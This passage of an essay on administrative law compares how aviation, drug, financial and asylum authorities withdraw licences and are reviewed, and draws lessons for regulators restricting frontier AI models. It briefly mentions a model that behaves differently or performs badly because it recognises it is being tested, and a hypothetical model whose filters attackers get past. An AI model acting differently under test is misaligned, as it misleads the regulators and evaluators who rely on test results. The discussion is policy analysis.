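*Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018) extends this to a reviewer that was a court in the ordinary sense. Portugal's judicial council suspended a judge for 240 days, partly for allegedly calling an inspector a liar by telephone, which she denied. The council refused to hear her in person. The Supreme Court also refused a hearing, and held that it could correct only gross and obvious errors in the findings. The European Court found a violation because the penalty was severe, the case depended on whom to believe, and deciding that required no special expertise.

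The judgment sets out the factors to consider: the subject of the decision and how far it called for expertise or discretion, the fairness of the original procedure, and what the parties actually disagree about. For an order against an AI model, these factors favour close review of some disputes and deference on others. If the ministry says that the company knew about the trick for months and hid it, and the company denies this, the dispute is much like the Portuguese one, and an independent body should hear the witnesses. Whether society should tolerate 12 successful attackers in 100 is a policy choice, which a European court could leave to the deputy minister. Technical disputes, such as whether a model performed badly in a test because it recognised the test, are harder to classify. They are questions of fact, but they also need expertise, which the Court has treated as a reason for judges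 to hold back.

### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

An invented example shows why it matters how closely a reviewer looks. Suppose a regulator receives 100 alarms, 20 about dangerous models and 80 about safe ones. The assessor flags 18 of the dangerous models and 12 of the safe ones. The decision-maker restricts all 30, so 40% of the orders are mistaken, and the 2 dangerous models the assessor missed stay on the market. All 30 developers appeal.

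A searching reviewer overturns 75% of the wrong orders and 10% of the right ones. A deferential reviewer overturns only 10% of the wrong orders, and we assume for simplicity that it overturns none of the right ones.

| Type of review | Safe models still restricted | Dangerous models the reviewer frees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| Deferential | 10.8 | 0 |
| Searching | 3 | 1.8 |

The deferential reviewer changes very little, so an appeal would hardly ever help a developer with a good case. The searching reviewer spares another 7.8 safe models from restriction but frees 1.8 dangerous ones, a ratio of about 4.3 to 1. On these figures, searching review does more good than harm only if freeing one dangerous model is less than about 4.3 times as bad as needlessly restricting one safe model.

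That condition may well hold for a model that writes slightly better phishing emails. It almost certainly does not hold for a model that could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, and a government could reasonably argue for deference in that case. But the ratio also depends on the reviewer's skill. A reviewer with good technical help might still overturn 75% of the wrong orders but only 1% of the justified ones, which would free 0.18 dangerous models and raise the break-even figure to about 43.

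The table also covers only two outcomes of a review, keeping the order or lifting it. In merits review, the tribunal could replace a withdrawal with a cap on requests, which might remove most of the danger at a much lower cost. Review can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. If the engineers know that an outsider will read their test logs, they may catch some of the 12 false alarms themselves.

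### Delay, expertise and responsibility

In Larkin's case, the dispute over whether the board was allowed to hold the hearing took eighteen months, though the board could have suspended him for six at most. A frontier model may be obsolete after eighteen months, so a developer that failed to get a stay could win its case too late to sell the model.

People further from a case also know less about it. The U.S. Department of Justice described this problem with the APA's separation rule in its 1947 manual. An agency's chief lawyer who supervises prosecutions gets most involved in the difficult cases, and so cannot advise the agency's head where the advice would be most useful. The Department recommended keeping some senior specialists out of investigations so they could advise on decisions. An AI office could do the same, but only if it had enough engineers for two teams. Portugal's Constitutional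 Court once used a similar argument to defend letting the Supreme Court review the discipline of judges. It said that judges close to the subject understand it better, even if their closeness raises questions about impartiality.

Review can also make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose a tribunal replaces the deputy minister's withdrawal order with a cap on requests, and an attacker then gets through. She can blame the tribunal, and the tribunal can say it relied on her engineers' figures. She might also issue a weak order because she expects the tribunal to fix it, while the tribunal upholds it because it assumes she knows best.

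Lord Hoffmann's division of labour reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the tribunal decides the disputed facts afresh and the deputy minister decides how much risk to tolerate, voters know whom to hold responsible for that choice, and the company gets an independent answer about what its model can do. But the tribunal would then send the case back to her with corrected findings, which takes longer than changing the order itself and could be hard to justify in urgent cases.

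## How are licences taken away in aviation, medicine and finance?

Regulators that withdraw licences have to decide how much time to allow for review. In US aviation, an outside body must finish its review of an emergency order within about ten weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took two and a half years to withdraw the drug Makena, which stayed on sale throughout. The UK's financial regulator separated its investigators further from its decision-makers, then reversed part of that separation to save time.

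### Grounding a pilot

Pilots, airlines and repair stations in the United States need certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If an inspector suspects that a pilot is unsafe, the FAA both investigates and decides whether to suspend or revoke the certificate. The pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency.

In an ordinary case the pilot has 20 days to appeal. The NTSB's *How to file an Appeal* explains that an appeal made in time postpones the order until a judge or the board has decided, so the pilot can keep flying. The FAA can prevent this by telling the NTSB that there is an emergency and that safety requires the order to apply immediately. The pilot must then hand over the certificate before any hearing.

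The U.S. Code (2020) and the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* set the timetable for these cases:

1. Within 48 hours of receiving the order, the pilot can ask the NTSB to review the FAA's claim that there is an emergency.
2. The NTSB must answer within five days of that request. If it finds no emergency, it stays the order, and the pilot can fly again while the appeal continues.
3. The pilot has 10 days from the date of the order's service to appeal against the order itself.
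4. The NTSB must decide the appeal within 60 days of its filing.

A pilot who uses all the available time learns by about day 7 whether the emergency finding stands, and by about day 70 whether the order stands. The NTSB can rule on the finding early because it can decide whether another two months of flying would be dangerous without first establishing everything the pilot did.

Congress added the emergency review in 2000. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reports that pilots' unions, airlines and aircraft owners all supported it, arguing that certificate holders had no due process at that stage. The article's title, however, raises the question of whether the review was meaningful. The FAA's rules, on the eCFR site, exclude some revocations from the review, including certain ones that follow a drug conviction.

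The NTSB's review of the order itself is a form of merits review. Under the text that FindLaw publishes, the NTSB need not accept the FAA's findings of fact and can replace a suspension or revocation with a fine. The U.S. Code (2009) required it to follow the FAA's interpretations of the law and published guidance on penalties, unless an interpretation was arbitrary or unlawful, but Congress has since removed that duty.

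Whoever loses at the NTSB can go to a federal appeals court. According to Judge Henderson's opinion for the court, Michael Gorman, a commercial pilot, did so after the NTSB upheld an emergency revocation based on a finding that he had deliberately broken aviation rules. The NTSB, a specialist body outside the FAA, had already examined the facts, so the judges did not have to.

The NTSB doesn't answer to the FAA, so its review is independent in the sense used here. But after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can probably remove NTSB members at will, and he also chooses the head of the FAA. The developer of a frontier model might have more reason to worry about this than a pilot does, because presidents rarely care about one pilot's certificate.

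Deadlines alone also don't show how often the NTSB corrects the FAA, and they may be easier to meet in aviation than elsewhere. Many aviation cases depend on what one person did on one flight, under rules that already existed. In the hypothetical case of the AI model with weak filters, the tribunal might need new experiments with hundreds of amateurs and might struggle to finish in 60 days. The seven-day ruling would be easier to copy, because a tribunal could quickly consider whether attackers were likely to use the trick in the next two months and whether a cap on requests would hold them off for that long.

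### Makena, from failed trial to withdrawal

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure of benefit, in this case the number of premature births. The manufacturer then had to run a second trial to confirm that the drug also made babies healthier.

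The second trial had 1,708 participants, almost four times as many as the first. It found no significant effect on the babies' health and no significant reduction in births before 35 weeks. The process that followed took about four years, and Witten (2023) records most of it in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial fails |
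| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes to withdraw approval |
| 14 October 2020 | The manufacturer asks for a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing and appoints a presiding officer |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| 19 January 2023 | The presiding officer recommends withdrawal |
| April 2023 | The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdraw approval, with immediate effect |

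The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research had approved Makena, and it later assessed the new trial and argued for withdrawal at the hearing. The FDA separated the centre from the officials making the decision so that it would not decide its own case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the commissioner's office makes the final decision and may take advice from anyone in the FDA except the centre's representatives and the lawyers who help them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also barred the commissioner's lawyers from discussing the case with the centre before the decision.

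Janet Woodcock, the FDA's acting commissioner in 2021, had been involved when the drug centre considered Makena, so she withdrew from the case and passed her role to the chief scientist. The presiding officer, Celia Witten, came from the FDA centre that regulates biological products. She spent a year settling disputes about documents and preparing questions for the advisory committee. She then chaired the hearing and wrote a recommendation, but she did not make the final decision. Shortly before that decision, the FDA ended the separation between the commissioner's office and the drug centre so that they could plan the next steps together, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

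All of this came before the decision, which is the main difference from aviation. The centre made the proposal, and the commissioner's office decided after hearing both sides. Nobody outside the FDA would have reviewed the decision unless the manufacturer had then gone to court.

### Three votes

The advisory committee had fifteen voting members, most of them practising obstetricians. Witten asked them three questions. All fifteen said the second trial had not confirmed that Makena helped babies, and the manufacturer agreed. Thirteen said the evidence as a whole did not show that the drug prevented premature birth, one said it did and one abstained. Fourteen said Makena should not stay on the market while someone ran another trial, and one said it should.

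The first two questions concern assessment and the last concerns the decision. Witten asked the last one separately because, under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug if a trial fails to confirm its benefit, so the findings did not determine the outcome.

The member who abstained did so because nobody had shown that Makena was ineffective. Others on the committee agreed that the two trials had not settled whether the drug worked, but they voted no because the manufacturer had the burden of proving that it did. If the FDA had instead needed to prove that Makena was ineffective, it might well have lost.

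Covis Pharma, which acquired the manufacturer during the dispute, had a serious case for keeping Makena on the market. The second trial had taken place mostly outside the United States, among women at lower risk than those in the first. Covis proposed restricting Makena to women at high risk, instead of withdrawing it, while the company ran a new trial. Some patient groups supported keeping the drug because premature birth is especially common among Black women, who had few other options.

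But the evidence for a high-risk group came from 87 women in the second trial, and Covis itself said this evidence only suggested a hypothesis. The drug centre had looked for a benefit in other subgroups and found none. Witten concluded that the proposed restriction had no better support than the original approval. She added that keeping an ineffective drug on sale might discourage companies from developing a better one, which would not help the women at highest risk.

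### What the delay cost

The FDA took ten months to agree to a hearing after it was requested, and another fourteen months passed before the hearing took place. Doctors could still prescribe the drug during that time, although it had no confirmed benefit and, as Fortune (2023) reported, can cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions. Many doctors had stopped anyway, and Covis said use had fallen by 45% since the second trial was published.

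The long process gave the manufacturer, patients and critics a public hearing, and gave the FDA a detailed record to defend in court. It is harder to argue that the process improved the decision, because the drug centre reached its conclusion in 2020 and the committee, Witten and the commissioner all agreed with it.

The eventual withdrawal was abrupt. Covis asked for time to let current patients finish their courses and to use up its stock. The FDA refused because it saw no reason to keep a drug approved when its risks outweighed its benefits, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA acknowledged that some of the drug was already in distribution.

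Fortune reported that the FDA had never before forced a company to remove a drug that it had approved on early evidence, because companies had always agreed to withdraw them. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) counts one earlier case, the cancer drug Avastin in 2011, but Avastin lost only its approval for breast cancer and stayed on sale for other uses.

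Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, too late to affect the Makena case. A company can now have a meeting and a written appeal instead of the kind of hearing that Covis had. The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, and withdrew it in February 2024. Gaffney (2024) calculates in *Accelerated Removal* that this took nearly two years less than the previous withdrawal. Much of the delay over Makena therefore came from a particular kind of hearing, which Congress could change without giving up drug licensing.

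### When people may die before the hearing

US law also has a much faster route. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The company then gets an expedited hearing under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. The Secretary must make the decision to suspend personally and cannot delegate it to the FDA.

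The Secretary's power to suspend a drug went unused for its first fifteen years. In April 1977 a consumer organisation asked Joseph Califano, then Secretary, to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug that sometimes caused a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA held a public hearing within three weeks and sent Califano two reports. He suspended the drug on 25 July. Several doctors and patients sued, and the judge described the evidence in the opinion, *Forsham v. Califano* (Corcoran 1977).

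The FDA's drug bureau estimated that phenformin would kill between 4 and 60 patients a month. The ordinary withdrawal procedure might take another six to twelve months, and between 10 and 700 people could die in that time. Califano decided that even such a rough estimate justified acting before the full hearing.

The doctors and patients argued that an imminent hazard had to be a sudden crisis, and that the FDA had long known about much of the data. Corcoran disagreed, holding that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could finish. He asked only whether Califano had rationally connected the facts to his choice, and he noted that respectable scientists disagreed about the drug. On that standard, he refused to block the suspension. He also refused to give the government final judgment without a trial, because the parties still disputed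 important facts.

This emergency order took effect more slowly than an FAA order. Califano gave most patients 90 days to change treatment, so general sales ended six months after the petition. He also arranged for the few patients for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks to keep getting it. The plaintiffs said that a power to suspend immediately did not include a power to suspend gradually or with exceptions. Corcoran thought both the delay and the exception were reasonable. An AI regulator with a similar power might want the same flexibility, for instance to let hospitals keep using a model while they find a replacement.

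A later Secretary, Margaret Heckler, declined to use the power against phenylbutazone and a related painkiller. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she compared the risk of death from two blood disorders with the rates in the phenformin decision and found it too low to justify suspension. The first suspension, of phenformin, had become a benchmark for later decisions. AI regulators have no comparable benchmark yet, because there is no agreed death rate for a model that helps attackers.

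Between a suspension by the Secretary and a full withdrawal, the FDA relies heavily on persuasion. BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos* reports that the FDA asked Amgen on 16 January 2026 to withdraw Tavneos, a drug for a rare blood vessel disease, and that Amgen refused twelve days later. The FDA linked the drug to 76 liver injuries, eight of them fatal, and formally proposed withdrawal in April, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 drug safety fronts to watch*. The agency also believed the drug's original developer had improperly changed some patients' results in the main trial.

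Amgen says the changes corrected a few errors. In July it asked for a hearing and presented Duke Clinical Research Institute's new analysis of the trial, which found that Tavneos worked as well as a standard steroid but no better, according to BioSpace's *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*. The EU revoked its approval in August, as Kansteiner (2026) reported in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*. In late October the US withdrawal was still only a proposal, according to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*.

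### Finance: a committee gains independence and loses cases

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses financial firms in the UK. Its staff supervise the firms, gather evidence and propose action. The Regulatory Decisions Committee (RDC), a committee of the FCA's board that takes no part in investigations, decided many contested cases.

Much of the committee's separation from the investigators results from a case that the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, partly lost in 2005. A tribunal upheld only part of the authority's case against the insurer Legal & General over the sale of endowment mortgages, and critics objected that the authority's investigators could talk to the committee in private. The authority reviewed its procedures, ended the private contact and gave the committee its own lawyers.

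Sixteen years later the FCA worried more about delay. Independent reviews had criticised its handling of two failed investment businesses, London Capital & Finance and the Connaught funds, so in November 2021 it moved several kinds of decision from the committee to its own executives, as the FCA's *Issuing statutory notices* (2021) explains. Executives now decide whether to license a firm, restrict its business to prevent harm, cancel its licence in a straightforward case, or start court proceedings. The committee still decides cases in which the FCA wants to punish someone, for example with a fine or a ban from the industry.

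The FCA reasoned that punishment usually concerns past misconduct and can wait, while a firm that is harming its customers may do more harm each week. The same division could apply to AI. If the company in the invented case had an unexpected weakness in its filters, the regulator's executives would decide whether to restrict the model, and a committee would decide whether to fine the company for hiding the weakness.

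Most of the 32 organisations and people who responded to the FCA's plan liked its aims but opposed its method. They feared that executives would side with colleagues and share their blind spots. They had some grounds for concern, because under the new procedure executives may take advice from lawyers who have also helped the staff proposing the action, and they hear a firm in person only in exceptional circumstances. A senior committee can also now consist of two people instead of three.

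The FCA replied that the law has never required an independent decision-maker, only one who did not gather the evidence, and that the executives meet this condition. It also pointed out that the RDC was never fully independent, since it belongs to the FCA's board. Firms that want an outside opinion can go to the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears the case afresh.

That reply is persuasive for a firm that can survive until the tribunal rules. But for a small firm that has to stop trading immediately, the first decision may be the only one that matters, and the FCA has made that decision less independent. The tribunal also has less power over restrictions than over fines. If it disagrees with a fine, it can decide the right one itself, but under the Financial Services and Markets Act it can only send a restriction back to the FCA with findings that the FCA must follow. This arrangement is close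 to Lord Hoffmann's division of labour between courts and accountable officials.

### The three systems compared

| | Emergency order in aviation | Makena | FCA restriction since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the alarm | Usually FAA inspectors | A trial that the FDA required | Usually FCA supervisors |
| Who assesses | FAA staff | The FDA's drug centre, with outside experts | FCA staff |
| Who decides | The FAA | The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist | FCA executives outside the investigation |
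| What happens meanwhile | The pilot is grounded | The drug stays on sale | The FCA can make the restriction apply at once |
| Who reviews | The NTSB, then a court | A court, if the company sues | The Upper Tribunal, then a higher court |
| How long it takes | About 70 days to the NTSB's ruling | 30 months from proposal to decision | No fixed period |

The FDA gave Makena's maker the most elaborate hearing before the decision, and the public bore the risk in the meantime. The FAA puts the risk of waiting for a review on the pilot, but limits the wait to about ten weeks. The aviation arrangement suits an urgent danger better, provided the reviewer can finish on time. It would be bad for an AI developer if the reviewer needed a year to understand the tests.

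### Should AI have its own FDA?

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a safety review for AI before wide release, similar to the FDA's. Others have since made the same comparison, usually with the approval of new drugs in mind. But a regulator that grants approvals also has to be able to withdraw them, and the cases of the drugs Makena and Tavneos are relevant to both powers.

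The best argument for the model is that the FDA makes companies produce evidence. The FDA required Makena's second trial as a condition of approval, and without that trial doctors might still be prescribing the drug. In the invented AI case, the government learned about the weak filters from a university researcher who happened to write in. A licensing agency could require developers to look for such weaknesses before and after release. It would also employ people able to check the results. The FDA's drug centre reanalysed both Makena trials and could explain to the committee why it rejected the manufacturer's explanation.

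Accelerated approval might suit AI particularly well, because nobody fully understands a new model when it is released. An agency could allow the model based on early tests, restrict its riskiest uses, and set a date by which the developer must supply better evidence. If the developer missed the deadline, the agency could act without proving that the model was dangerous.

Critics reply that a drug is much simpler to license. Makena was one substance for one condition, and the FDA could count premature births. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that approval rules fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. If a regulator had to approve each change, a developer might have to wait for permission to fix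 a filter, but if the regulator approved only the first version, the approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use.

Trials are also less informative about AI than about drugs. Patients in a drug trial resemble later patients reasonably well, but a few hundred volunteers testing an AI system may not resemble the most capable attacker, who will search for whatever the testers missed. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug does not do.

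The FDA's approach is also hard to apply to AI because it weighs risks against benefits. The FDA withdrew Makena largely because nobody could show a benefit, although the known risks were moderate. An AI agency would have to decide what counts as a benefit when the same model helps a hospital, a novelist and a fraudster. It could consider only danger, but then it would have no basis for permitting a dangerous model that does a great deal of good. Requiring proof of benefit would also be expensive, and large developers could afford it more easily than small ones.

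Makena's withdrawal took thirty months, which would be too long for a frontier model, but the Pepaxto case suggests that the FDA can move much faster under different rules. A legislature could copy the FDA's demand for evidence and take emergency orders and review deadlines from aviation, where the FAA also licenses before it revokes. It would still have trouble with models whose weights are public. Covis warned that pharmacies might make their own versions of Makena after the withdrawal, and Witten answered that keeping the approval was the wrong way to deal with that risk. Copying is harder to prevent with a published model, because it doesn't require the ingredients or licence that a pharmacy needs.

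## What does asylum show about judging a future danger?

An asylum official has to judge harm that has not happened yet, whereas the FDA could count premature births after Makena's second trial. An applicant says that the police or a militia will harm her if she goes home, and the official must estimate how likely that is, usually from little evidence. If the official wrongly refuses her and the state deports her, a court ruling in her favour may come too late to help. A regulator judging whether attackers will misuse a frontier model also has to predict harm, and may be unable to undo a mistake.

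The legal tests for asylum concern future danger. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024), a refugee is someone outside their country with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. People who don't meet that definition can still get "subsidiary protection" if they would face a real risk of serious harm on return. Officials can't gather some of the evidence because they aren't allowed to question the alleged persecutors in a way that would reveal the application.

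Asylum law can require only a low probability of persecution. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a fear can be well founded even if persecution is less likely than not, and it used a 10% chance as an example.

### Country evidence and personal evidence

An invented country has 400 independent journalists. The police tortured 12 of them last year, which is 3%. But 10 of the 12 were among the 40 who write about the army, so the risk was 25% for those 40 and about 0.6% for the other 360. If the official deciding a journalist's asylum claim uses a 10% threshold, the claim depends on whether the official believes that she wrote about the army.

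Many asylum systems have specialists who research conditions in claimants' home countries but do not decide individual claims. They collect laws, news reports and the findings of human rights organisations, and answer questions from the officials who handle the cases. Norway's unit, Landinfo, provides information to both the directorate that decides claims and the board that hears appeals. The British Home Office's unit publishes notes that combine information about a country with guidance on how to decide claims from its nationals, which may make it harder for an official to tell the evidence from the policy.

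The EU Asylum Agency researches countries of origin and publishes a common analysis of some of them, which national officials must take into account. The agency can send experts to help with interviews, but only the national "determining authority", such as Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, may decide a claim. That authority must examine each claim individually and impartially, using up-to-date information from national, EU and international sources. The applicant is entitled to an interview and to see the country information the authority relied on.

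General evidence can also support a presumption that a country is safe. The EU and its member states can list a country as a safe country of origin, which makes it quicker to reject asylum claims from there. An applicant can still show that the country is not safe for her. If conditions get worse, the European Commission can suspend an EU-wide listing for six months, but the suspension lapses unless the Commission proposes removing the country permanently within three months.

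A government might choose its sources to get the listing it wants. In *Alace*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national listings must be open to judicial review (EU Law Analysis, 2026). Applicants and courts must be able to see the sources behind a listing, and courts may consult others. The court was interpreting an older directive, but according to EU Law Analysis, nothing suggests that the new rules have overturned the ruling.

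### Taking protection away

Regulation 2024/1348 applies to asylum claims made, and withdrawals of protection begun, on or after 12 June 2026. The authority can reopen a refugee's case when new evidence gives it reason to reconsider. It must tell the refugee in writing why it is doing so, obtain current information about the country, and let the refugee respond in a written statement and in an interview or hearing. If it then withdraws protection, it must give its reasons in writing and explain how to challenge the decision.

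This resembles the notice that US agencies must give licence holders, but the asylum procedure has no exception for urgent cases. The refugee can't block a withdrawal by refusing to take part, because the authority may decide without her statement. Some countries give the withdrawal decision to a court instead of the asylum authority.

### An appeal on today's facts

If the authority refuses or withdraws someone's protection, that person can appeal to a court or tribunal. The European Union requires this body, whatever national law calls it, to be a third party in relation to the authority that made the decision. The court or tribunal that first hears the appeal must carry out a "full and ex nunc" examination. "Full" means that it examines the facts as well as the law, and "ex nunc" (Latin for "from now") means that it uses the facts as they stand when it examines the case.

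Suppose the authority refuses the journalist in March, when 3% of journalists are at risk, and the army seizes power in June. A court that hears her appeal in September must take the coup into account, even though the authority could not have known about it. The rule can also work against her. If a new government instead frees the imprisoned journalists in June, she may lose her appeal even if the authority should have granted her asylum in March.

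An asylum court has to decide whether it is safe to send someone back now, so it cannot rely on old facts alone. By comparison, the EU's re-examination of a medicine uses only the data the experts had the first time, and the High Court in *Bryan* could not hear new evidence. Those limits make sense if the aim is to find out whether the original decision-maker made a mistake.

Most people can stay in the country until the deadline for appealing has passed and, if they appeal in time, until the court of first instance rules. The deadline is between two weeks and one month in ordinary cases and between five and ten days for claims that the law treats as weak. The exceptions include some people whose claims are rejected as unfounded, most people who make repeat claims, and refugees who lose their protection because they are a danger to national security. They can ask a court to let them stay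 during the appeal. They have at least five days to ask, and the court must look at both the facts and the law.

In February 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/463* (2026) added another exception, for people whom a member state refuses because they could get protection in a safe country outside the EU. The stated purpose was to make the procedure more efficient. According to the preamble, the state still should not deport them before the deadline for appealing has passed, or during an appeal if deportation might expose them to persecution.

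### American immigration judges

The US system has more levels of review, but most of them belong to the executive branch:

1. An asylum officer in the Department of Homeland Security interviews people who apply on their own initiative. The officer can grant asylum or refer someone without legal status to an immigration court.
2. An immigration judge hears the claim afresh. People whom the government is already trying to deport start here.
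3. The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the judge's decision.
4. A federal court of appeals can review the Board's decision, but it uses the existing record and must accept the findings of fact unless any reasonable person would have to disagree.

Immigration judges and members of the Board of Immigration Appeals work for the Justice Department, which the Attorney General heads. The Attorney General can take a case from the Board and decide it personally, and the ruling then binds every immigration judge. In 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions took the case of a woman from El Salvador whom the Board had found eligible for asylum, and used it to narrow protection for victims of domestic violence. Attorney General Merrick Garland vacated that ruling in 2021. Both changes to the legal test followed a change of administration and had little to do with how dangerous El Salvador was.

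The Supreme Court once tried to separate the people who judge these cases from the people who enforce immigration law. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the government wanted to deport a Chinese sailor who had overstayed his shore leave, and an immigration inspector had conducted the hearing. Inspectors did not judge cases they had investigated themselves, but an inspector might judge a colleague's investigation one day and have that colleague judge his the next. The government argued that the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on separating these jobs did not apply, because no statute expressly required a deportation hearing. Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the Court that the rules applied because the Constitution required a hearing.

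Congress exempted deportation hearings from those rules within months. In 1952 it wrote a separate procedure, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955) even though immigration officials supervised the officers who held the hearings. The officers were later called immigration judges, but they never got the protection that Jackson had tried to give them.

The administration that took office in January 2025 has used its control over the judges extensively. It fired nearly 100 of them in 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026). Dismissals and resignations cut the number of permanent judges from 726 in February 2025 to 553 a year later. The Justice Department has advertised for "deportation judges", and in May 2026 it swore in 82 new judges, most of them former immigration enforcement lawyers, prosecutors or military officers, according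 to CBS News' *Trump administration onboards largest-ever class of new immigration judges*.

The department says the previous administration forced the courts to run a "de facto amnesty", and that it is now following the law and finishing cases on time. The backlog fell by 341,006 cases in about a year, although Axios' *Inside Trump's purge of U.S. immigration courts* (2026) notes fewer new cases were arriving from the border. Some of the dismissed judges believe they were fired for not ordering enough deportations.

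One of them, Karen Donoso Stevens, says supervisors ordered her to reverse her own rulings. *Trump DOJ officials bail after fired judge blows the whistle* (Yemi, 2026) summarises the Washington Post's reporting on her case. The department said the Post's original story contained misleading statements but did not identify any.

A less disputed example concerns detention. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled that the policy of holding many immigrants without bond hearings was unlawful. The chief immigration judge then told her colleagues that the ruling did not bind them and that they should keep following the Board, according to Telegraph India's *US judge blocks Trump immigration policy mandating detention without bond hearings*. The federal judge threw out the Board's decision two months later.

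The law on firing immigration judges is unsettled. In 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled that the Constitution lets the Attorney General remove them without cause, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *reported justice department fired 20 immigration judges*. On 1 December a federal district court in Washington rejected that argument, according to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ dealt a stinging blow as judge rejects 'sweeping' power claim* (2026). Higher courts will probably have to settle the question, and *Trump v. Slaughter* gives the government a stronger argument than it had a year ago.

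The government also tried to limit the next level of review. A new rule would have cut the time for appealing to the Board from 30 days to 10 and dismissed each appeal unless a majority of the permanent members voted within 10 days to hear it. A federal judge blocked these parts of the rule in March 2026 because the government had not given the public a proper chance to comment, according to Common Dreams' *In Latest Blow to Trump's Mass Deportation Plan, Judge Blocks Overhaul*. That reason does not prevent the government from trying again with a proper comment period.

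### Same court, different judge

There is also a reasonable argument for supervising immigration judges, which is that they disagree enormously. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed decisions from every level of the US system below the Supreme Court:

| Level | Decisions | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum officers (884 people) | 133,000 | Seven years |
| Immigration judges (225 people) | 140,000 | Four and a half years |
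| Board of Immigration Appeals | 126,000 | Six years |
| Federal courts of appeals | 4,215 | 2004 and 2005 |

"Refugee Roulette" compared officials who worked in the same office and handled applicants of the same nationality. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

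Clerks often assigned cases at random, so the more generous officials probably did not simply get the stronger claims. Suppose the two Miami judges had each decided the same 100 Colombian cases. One would have granted 5 and the other 88, so they would have disagreed about at least 83 people. In each of those cases one judge must have been wrong, but we cannot tell from the data which one. Nobody systematically finds out what happens to people after deportation, and if someone is safe after getting asylum, that does not show that she would have been safe at home.

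Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that results varied greatly with the quality of the applicant's lawyer, the judge's gender and the judge's earlier career. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a judge's background caused the difference. The study recommends better training and more independent appeals, but not quotas for how many claims a judge should grant.

Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, wrote a reply to the study. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that he warned against drastic remedies and thought people sometimes have to live with the inconsistency. The US dismissals suggest why he may have been right. Firing the judges who grant the most claims would make results more uniform, but it would make them more accurate only if those judges were the ones making the mistakes.

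### Britain plans a new appeals body

In the UK, the Home Office decides asylum claims, and judges of the First-tier Tribunal hear appeals. The judges allowed close to half of the asylum appeals they decided in 2023 and 2024. That share isn't the Home Office's error rate across all its decisions, because people who receive protection don't appeal and conditions in a claimant's home country can change while an appeal is waiting. The share is still high, and without the tribunal many people with good claims would have had to leave.

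The waiting time for appeals is a serious problem. The Home Office's *New independent appeals body to speed up removals* reports an average wait of 61 weeks and a backlog of more than 150,000 immigration and asylum appeals. The government wants to replace the tribunal's immigration chamber with an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, which would start hearing appeals in late 2027. Trained adjudicators would decide the cases, and the authority could recruit more of them by drawing on a wider range of backgrounds. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, says the adjudicators will be entirely independent of the executive, according to the Law Gazette.

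Critics doubt this, partly because the new body would sit within the Home Office (Johnson, 2026, *Immigration*). Amnesty UK argues that the plan would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions (Electronic Immigration Network, *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny*).

Both sides can cite the bill's wording. The UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026) shows that in October 2026 the bill's first clause required the authority to "aim to" be fair and independent and to have regard to the public interest. It also prevented people from seeking judicial review of the authority's decisions. Some MPs wanted to turn the aim into a duty. Conservative MPs wanted to abolish appeals from the authority to the Upper Tribunal, a higher court.

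According to Quinn, in *Mahmood's immigration crackdown clears Commons despite Labour backbench rebellion*, the bill passed the Commons in November by 290 votes to 94. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) indicate that the version now before the House of Lords keeps the right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal but lets the Home Secretary ask the authority to speed up particular cases.

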